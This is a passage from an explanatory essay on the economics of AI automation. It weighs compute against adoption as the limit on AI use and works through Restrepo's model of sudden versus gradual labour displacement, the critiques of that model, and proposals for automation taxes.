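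Even a firm that answers yes to the Census question may use AI very little. An office where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one where AI agents process every invoice. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of workers in the jobs that AI could most easily automate, such as bookkeeping and data entry. These workers used AI for three times as many of the tasks it could help with as people in safer occupations did, but that was still a fraction of its potential. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring people about its products, but it also wants to sell more of them, and reports of low use are unlikely to help sales.

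People are starting to give AI whole tasks, though. In August 2026, Epoch AI published a survey of 1,106 employed US adults in which one in five said AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor.

### Whether chips or adoption is the tighter limit

Programmers' use of AI is the best evidence for a shortage of compute. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. About 14 million software engineers worldwide were using AI every day in 2025. Epoch AI calculated that if they all used it as heavily as those at Apple or Meta, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens a second. The chips could supply only 500 million at the longest reading length in the table above, so software engineers alone could have used the entire supply.

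Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply. The May analysis found that tokens processed worldwide were growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a given model was growing 3.4-fold. The comparison is rough because the count combines tokens from small and large models. The analysis also found that the chips could have handled all the world's traffic if every request were short or of medium length. So the shortage is mainly in long, difficult work, which AI would need to do to take over more of a job.

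Three-quarters of workplaces don't use AI at all, which supports the view that adoption is the limit. If tokens became free, programmers would probably start more agents right away, but most small firms would still have to decide what to use them for and provide job-specific training. For many tasks, computing already costs little compared with wages. GPT-5 could do some software tasks for $1 to $10 that would take an engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100. Employers who pass up such savings must be held back mainly by something other than the price of computing.

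AI companies' revenue supports the same conclusion. If only a fifth of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate served paying customers at October 2026 prices, they would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Li and Bye warn that there could be a glut of AI agents. Falling prices could explain part of the gap without leaving any chips idle, but customers would still need to find much more work for AI.

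For most US employers, then, adoption is probably a tighter limit than compute at present. Compute is the tighter limit for software companies and others that already use AI heavily. Either limit could change after a large upgrade. Giving every American knowledge worker one digital counterpart, at 2.7 million tokens a day, would take about 3.1 billion tokens a second. At the end of 2025, the chips in the table could have supplied that if they had done nothing else and each request had 25,000 tokens to read. With 128,000 tokens to read per request, they could have supplied about a sixth of what was needed.

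If a new model were so easy to use that most employers wanted it within a few months, they would soon be competing for the same chips, a situation Restrepo analyzes in a theoretical model of sudden and gradual automation. The higher prices would delay replacement most in low-paid jobs. At $27 for an eight-hour day, a digital worker costs about $3.40 an hour. If that price rose sixfold, a digital worker would no longer be cheaper than a clerk on $20 an hour, but it would remain cheaper than a programmer on $75 an hour until the price had risen more than twentyfold.

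## Restrepo's model of sudden and gradual automation

An employer that hasn't automated a job may be waiting for better software or for cheaper computers. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, uses a mathematical model to show that this difference affects how suddenly AI replaces people. When compute is scarce, AI takes over each kind of work gradually and wages change smoothly, but when compute is plentiful, a new ability can displace people and change wages as soon as it arrives.

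Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, defines AGI more broadly than usual, as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute. This includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. He models what would happen to jobs and pay if AGI arrived and compute kept growing, but he doesn't use the model to predict when AGI will arrive.

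### When it pays to replace a worker

The model divides the economy into tasks. The amount of work done in each task is

X = L + Q/α

L is the number of people doing the task, Q is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute needed to do one person's work. If α is 5, then 10 people and 100 units of compute do as much as 30 people (10 + 100/5). If software can't do the task at all, α is infinite. Better software lowers α, sometimes from infinity to a finite number.

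A finite α makes automation possible but not necessarily worthwhile. If one unit of compute costs A to rent, replacing one person costs A × α, and a firm automates when the wage is higher than that. With α at 5 and compute at $3 a unit, AI costs $15, so it replaces someone who earns $20 for the same work but not someone who earns $12. The rent depends on what else people want to use the compute for.

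The model therefore has an ability date, when α becomes finite, and something like a capacity date, when there is enough compute to make automation profitable. It has no separate adoption date, because firms automate as soon as doing so saves them money.

### Waiting for compute or waiting for software

Restrepo describes two extreme paths to AGI. In a compute-binding transition, software can already do a task, but firms leave it to people until compute is plentiful enough. In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is already plentiful, so firms automate a task as soon as software can do it.

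Restrepo's Proposition 7 covers the compute-binding case. Suppose accountants do bookkeeping, tax returns and business advice, and bookkeeping takes the least compute. AI takes over bookkeeping first, and accountants gradually move into the other two tasks. As they move, their wage falls at the same rate as the price of compute. Once they have all left bookkeeping, their wage rises again because economic growth raises demand for the work that only people do. Eventually it's high enough for firms to start automating tax returns. Business advice is automated last, and accountants keep giving it alongside AI, paid what the equivalent compute would cost. Individual wages never change abruptly, and total wages across the economy rise throughout.

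Proposition 8 covers the algorithm-binding case, where tasks are automated in the order that developers finish the software for them. Once software can do bookkeeping, the number of accountants doing it drops at once. Their wage may jump up or down, depending partly on how much the software raises output. But their wage always drops when software can do their last remaining task, because they lose the extra pay they earned when only they could do it and have no other task to move to. Total wages across the economy can also jump in either direction.

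Both propositions assume that the economy can't keep growing without more of every kind of work, and that using more compute in one part of the economy makes people's work elsewhere more valuable. Proposition 7 also assumes that compute grows smoothly. If a huge data centre opened in one day, even a compute-binding transition could have a sudden step.

Automation is likely to be partly sudden and partly gradual. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that software may limit the automation of some tasks while compute limits others. These limits can also affect each other. In slides for a talk on his paper, Restrepo suggests that a few very valuable uses of AI, such as scientific research, could take up so much compute that they delay automation in the rest of the economy.

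### Two tasks and a hundred workers

A hypothetical example, not from Restrepo's paper, shows the difference in numbers. An economy has two tasks and 100 workers who can do either. Its output is √(X₁X₂), so it produces nothing if either task goes undone. Software can do only task 1, and α is 1, so one unit of compute replaces one worker.

Output is highest when both tasks get the same amount of work. With Q units of compute, that happens when (100 − Q)/2 people do task 1 and the rest do task 2. Compute grows from 0 to 100 in steps of 20:

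| Compute | Workers in task 1 | Workers in task 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 60 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 80 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If all 100 units of compute already exist when the software arrives, the number of people in task 1 falls from 50 to 0 at once, and output jumps from 50 to 100. The economy ends up in the same state, but 50 people have to change tasks on the same day instead of 10 at each step.

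Wages stay at 0.50 on both paths because anyone can switch tasks instantly and at no cost. Real workers can't do that. If 50 people are stuck in each task, the wage in task 1 is ½√(X₂/X₁) and the wage in task 2 is ½√(X₁/X₂), which is what one more worker would add to output:

| Compute | Task 1 wage | Task 2 wage | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 51 |
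| 40 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 52 |
| 60 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 54 |
| 80 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 56 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 58 |

If 100 units of compute already exist when the software arrives, wages go straight from the top row to the bottom one. The task 1 wage falls by 42%, from 0.50 to 0.29, while the task 2 wage rises to 0.87. Total wages rise from 50 to about 58, so looking only at the total would miss the loss in task 1. If compute grows gradually, the task 1 wage eventually falls just as far, but workers have time to save or learn task 2.

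If the people in task 1 eventually learn task 2 and all move there, output rises from 87 to 100 and everyone earns 0.50 again. Total wages fall from 58 back to 50 because the newcomers end the shortage that had pushed up pay in task 2. Retraining therefore helps the people who were stuck in task 1 but lowers the pay of the workers they join. The owners of the compute gain most, with their income rising from 29 to 50.

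### What a larger step does to wages

Restrepo doesn't directly study the size of upgrades. In his model, each task has a date on which software becomes able to do it, and his proofs about the transitions assume that no two tasks share a date. A large upgrade would violate that assumption by making many tasks feasible on the same date.

When compute is scarce, this makes little difference at first. In the example, AI with 20 units of compute can do the work of at most 20 people, whether the software can do one task or both. Even if AGI arrived overnight, it could not replace most workers until enough chips were available.

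When compute is plentiful, the effect on wages depends on which tasks the upgrade covers. If it can do only bookkeeping, accountants can move to tax returns and business advice, but if it can do all three, they have nothing to move to and their wages fall by the full amount at once.

A broader upgrade isn't always worse for wages, however. Return to the case where 50 people are stuck in each task and 100 units of compute are available. If the software can do both tasks from the start, firms divide the compute equally between them and every wage stays at 0.50. If it learns task 1 first and task 2 later, wages swing:

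| What software can do | Task 1 wage | Task 2 wage | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither task | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Task 1 only | 0.29 | 0.87 | 58 |
| Both tasks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 |

Two smaller steps therefore cause more disruption than one large one. The people in task 2 get a large raise and then lose it, which would be painful for anyone who had taken out a mortgage in between. But nobody in the model is unemployed, because people accept whatever wage the market offers. In a real economy, an upgrade that covered both tasks could put both groups out of work at once, and neither could find jobs in the other's occupation.

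The result also depends on both tasks needing the same amount of compute. Suppose task 2 needs four times as much as task 1. With 100 units available, replacing a worker in task 2 would cost about 1.15 (4 × 0.29), but that worker earns 0.87. Firms would use all their compute in task 1 and leave task 2 to people until they had more than 150 units. One large upgrade can therefore still displace people in stages.

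### Why total wages don't fall below their starting level

In Restrepo's Proposition 6, total wages never fall below their level before AI, because a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and work exactly as people did before. In the example, ten people, five from each task, would produce 5 there. If they added less than 5 to output in the wider economy, moving them to the zone would raise total output. Restrepo assumes that markets already arrange work to produce the most, so the ten must add at least 5. Their combined wages equal what they add, which is about 5.8 once software can do task 1.

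This protects workers only as a group, not the people in task 1, whose pay fell by 42%. It also compares wages with those in an economy without AI, so total wages can still fall from a later peak, as they do in the example when software learns task 2. Thompson and colleagues similarly think it's unclear whether workers would gain from automating the rest of today's partly automated economy. They cite research showing that wages tend to fall when automation takes over the most expert part of people's work.

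Even if total wages don't fall, workers' share of the economy shrinks. Once software can do both tasks in the example, 900 units of compute would raise output to 500, but total wages would still be 50, or 10% of output. In the model, labour's share of income eventually approaches zero. Restrepo suggests taxing the gains to pay everyone an income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the income from it.

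Wages stop keeping up because AI eventually does all "bottleneck" work, Restrepo's term for work the economy needs more of as it grows, such as producing energy. People may keep some "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or crafts, which the economy can grow without. These jobs could be stable, but their pay can't rise above the cost of the compute needed to replace the workers.

### When land and energy are scarce

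The argument about a zone without AI works only if people and compute are the only scarce resources. Farmers in the zone would need land, and so would the AI economy outside it.

To vary the example, suppose output is √(labour × land), with 100 workers and 100 plots. Wages and rents each total 50. Adding AI that does the work of 300 more people cuts each worker's wage from 0.50 to 0.25 and raises the rent on each plot from 0.50 to 1.00. The income of a worker who owns one plot rises from 1.00 to 1.25, while a worker who owns no land loses half their income.

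Restrepo acknowledges this problem but notes that the total of wages and land income would still rise, as it does here from 100 to 125, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That reassures only people who own land. He also expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) is much more pessimistic. He argues that new technology could keep wages up for many years by making people more productive, but that innovation must eventually run into physical limits. After that, more AI workers would compete for the same land and energy, and wages would fall, much as they did when populations grew before the Industrial Revolution. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. He stresses that people could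 still live well on dividends or government payments.

Barnett also describes a problem that could come sooner, which is that existing equipment might become the scarce resource because developers could add AI workers much faster than anyone can build railways or factories. A shortage of electricity would raise people's bills, but it would also limit how many copies of an AI could run and therefore how quickly they replaced workers.

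### Why physical work may take longer

Restrepo gives physical work a finite α, like all other tasks, and treats Q as a mixture of compute and energy when machines have to do the work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, objects that this makes physical work look too easy to automate. Moravec's paradox is that some things people do without thinking, such as picking up a cup, are harder for computers than things people find difficult, such as mathematics. Bara estimates that controlling a robot in real time can take thousands of times as much computing as reasoning, or more.

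If software can never do some essential physical task, workers keep a share of the economy's growth. In the first version of the two-task example, software can do only task 1. If compute grows to 400 units, all 100 people work in task 2, output is 200 and wages total 100. Workers still receive half of all income, and would do so however much compute there was. But former office workers would share in that income only if they could learn the physical work.

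Physical work only delays the outcome if it can be automated but requires far more compute than cognitive work. In Bara's numerical example, a physical task requires ten million times as much compute as a cognitive one. With compute growing by about 22% a year, the cognitive task is fully automated after 11.5 years and the physical one after about 92.

That growth rate is too slow, because the world's raw AI computing power has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, Bara's dates would come after about 2.4 and 19 years. Neither set of dates is a forecast, since compute may not keep growing so quickly for two decades and the example has a workforce of only about 500,000 people. But they show that even a very large difference in the computing power that jobs require might protect physical jobs for less than one career.

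In Restrepo's model, the amount of computing a task requires, α, varies by task, so Bara is wrong to say that Restrepo assumes it is the same for every task. They actually disagree about whether α is infinite for some essential physical work.

### Costs that the model leaves out

Firms in the model switch to AI as soon as it is cheaper than a person. They don't have to replace an old billing system or retrain the public, both of which AT&T had to do when it introduced dial telephones.

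α can't include these costs because it measures what AI costs to run, while reorganising an office is mostly a one-time expense. Suppose AI would save a firm $10,000 a year per job, but the firm must first spend $50,000 per job on reorganising. It would need five years to earn that back, and might wait in case a better version needs less reorganisation. Such delays could make the real transition gradual even where the model predicts a sudden one.

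Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do. It estimated that employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automating the tasks halved every year. Language models may spread faster because their price has been falling much more quickly than that, but the price doesn't include the cost of reorganising the office to use them.

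Restrepo's model also leaves out the work of checking what AI produces. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo's title, arguing that people *will* be missed because someone has to decide what AI should do, verify the results and take responsibility for them. Without enough checking, the economy would produce a great deal of work that only looks useful. The need for checking is a good reason to doubt a rapid transition with today's AI, which still makes mistakes that its users don't notice. It's a weaker objection to Restrepo's long-run result, because he assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work, including checking.

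### Whether governments should slow automation

If a sudden transition hurts people more than a gradual one, a government might want to slow it down. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) conclude that a temporary tax on automation can help, but that slower technological progress probably doesn't.

In the model, a machine that can do certain jobs gets cheaper over time, and workers leave those jobs at a limited rate. Those who remain can't earn more than the machine costs. If it does an hour's work for $20, their hourly wage is $20, and a 10% tax on the machine raises their wage to $22. The tax should gradually fall to zero as workers move to other jobs, because it helps fewer people and gives those who remain a reason to stay.

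Lehr and Restrepo applied the model to clerical, sales, factory and transport jobs in the United States from the mid-1980s. Workers who held these jobs in 1985 had about 16% less wage growth by 2007 than similar workers in other occupations. To reproduce this gap, they had to assume that only 2.7% of the affected workers moved to unaffected jobs each year, apart from retirement. At that rate, about three-quarters would still be in the affected jobs after ten years. The national quit rate of about 24% a year overstates how quickly workers leave these occupations, because a clerk who quits often becomes a clerk somewhere else. Attrition can therefore help a firm avoid layoffs while the workers who leave remain in a shrinking occupation.

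Without a tax, automation left the affected workers 1% to 3% worse off over their lives and everyone else about 8% better off. The best tax started at 7% to 16%, depending on how well people could save and share risks, and then declined. It improved the affected workers' position by 2 to 4 percentage points and reduced everyone else's gain by 1 to 2 points. When people could save, the best policy held back automation almost completely for the first four or five years. That works like announcing a technology in advance, so people can save or change jobs before it arrives.

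Slowing the technology itself to half its speed, by contrast, would have lowered average welfare by 0.42%, even without any tax. A small tax discourages only the least valuable uses of a machine, and the government can give the revenue back to people. Slower progress makes every use more expensive and raises no revenue. It can still help in some versions of the model, but it didn't in this case.

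Levy Yeyati makes a stronger case for slower adoption. In his model, firms automate too quickly because they ignore how their dismissals lengthen the queue for retraining. More retraining places would allow faster automation without pushing as many people out of work permanently. His result depends partly on how heavily he weighs unemployment against output. But his model fits a sudden AI upgrade better than the study of routine jobs does, because it includes people who can't find work.

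In *Optimal Gradualism*, the closest comparison to a sudden upgrade is Colombia's opening to trade. Cheap foreign goods already existed, much as compute already exists in an algorithm-binding transition, but high tariffs kept them out. From 1990 to 1992, the government cut average effective tariffs by about 45 percentage points. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that it should have cut them much more slowly, leaving them at a quarter of their original level in 2000. The rapid cut would have made sense only if about 20% of affected workers could change industries each year, but Lehr and Restrepo estimate that 3% could.

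But a modest tax might do little against a large AI upgrade. In the study of routine jobs, machines eventually cut costs by about 30%, so a 10% tax made a real difference to wages. A 10% tax on a digital worker would raise its cost from the earlier estimate of $3.40 an hour to $3.74. That would not help a clerk who earns $20 an hour and whose whole job the AI can do. Raising the AI's cost to the clerk's wage would take a tax of nearly 500%.

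Paying displaced workers directly would be better if the government could identify them, because firms could then use the cheaper technology without making those workers poorer. But Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for each dollar American workers lost to foreign competition, payments from the programme meant to compensate them rose by less than a cent.
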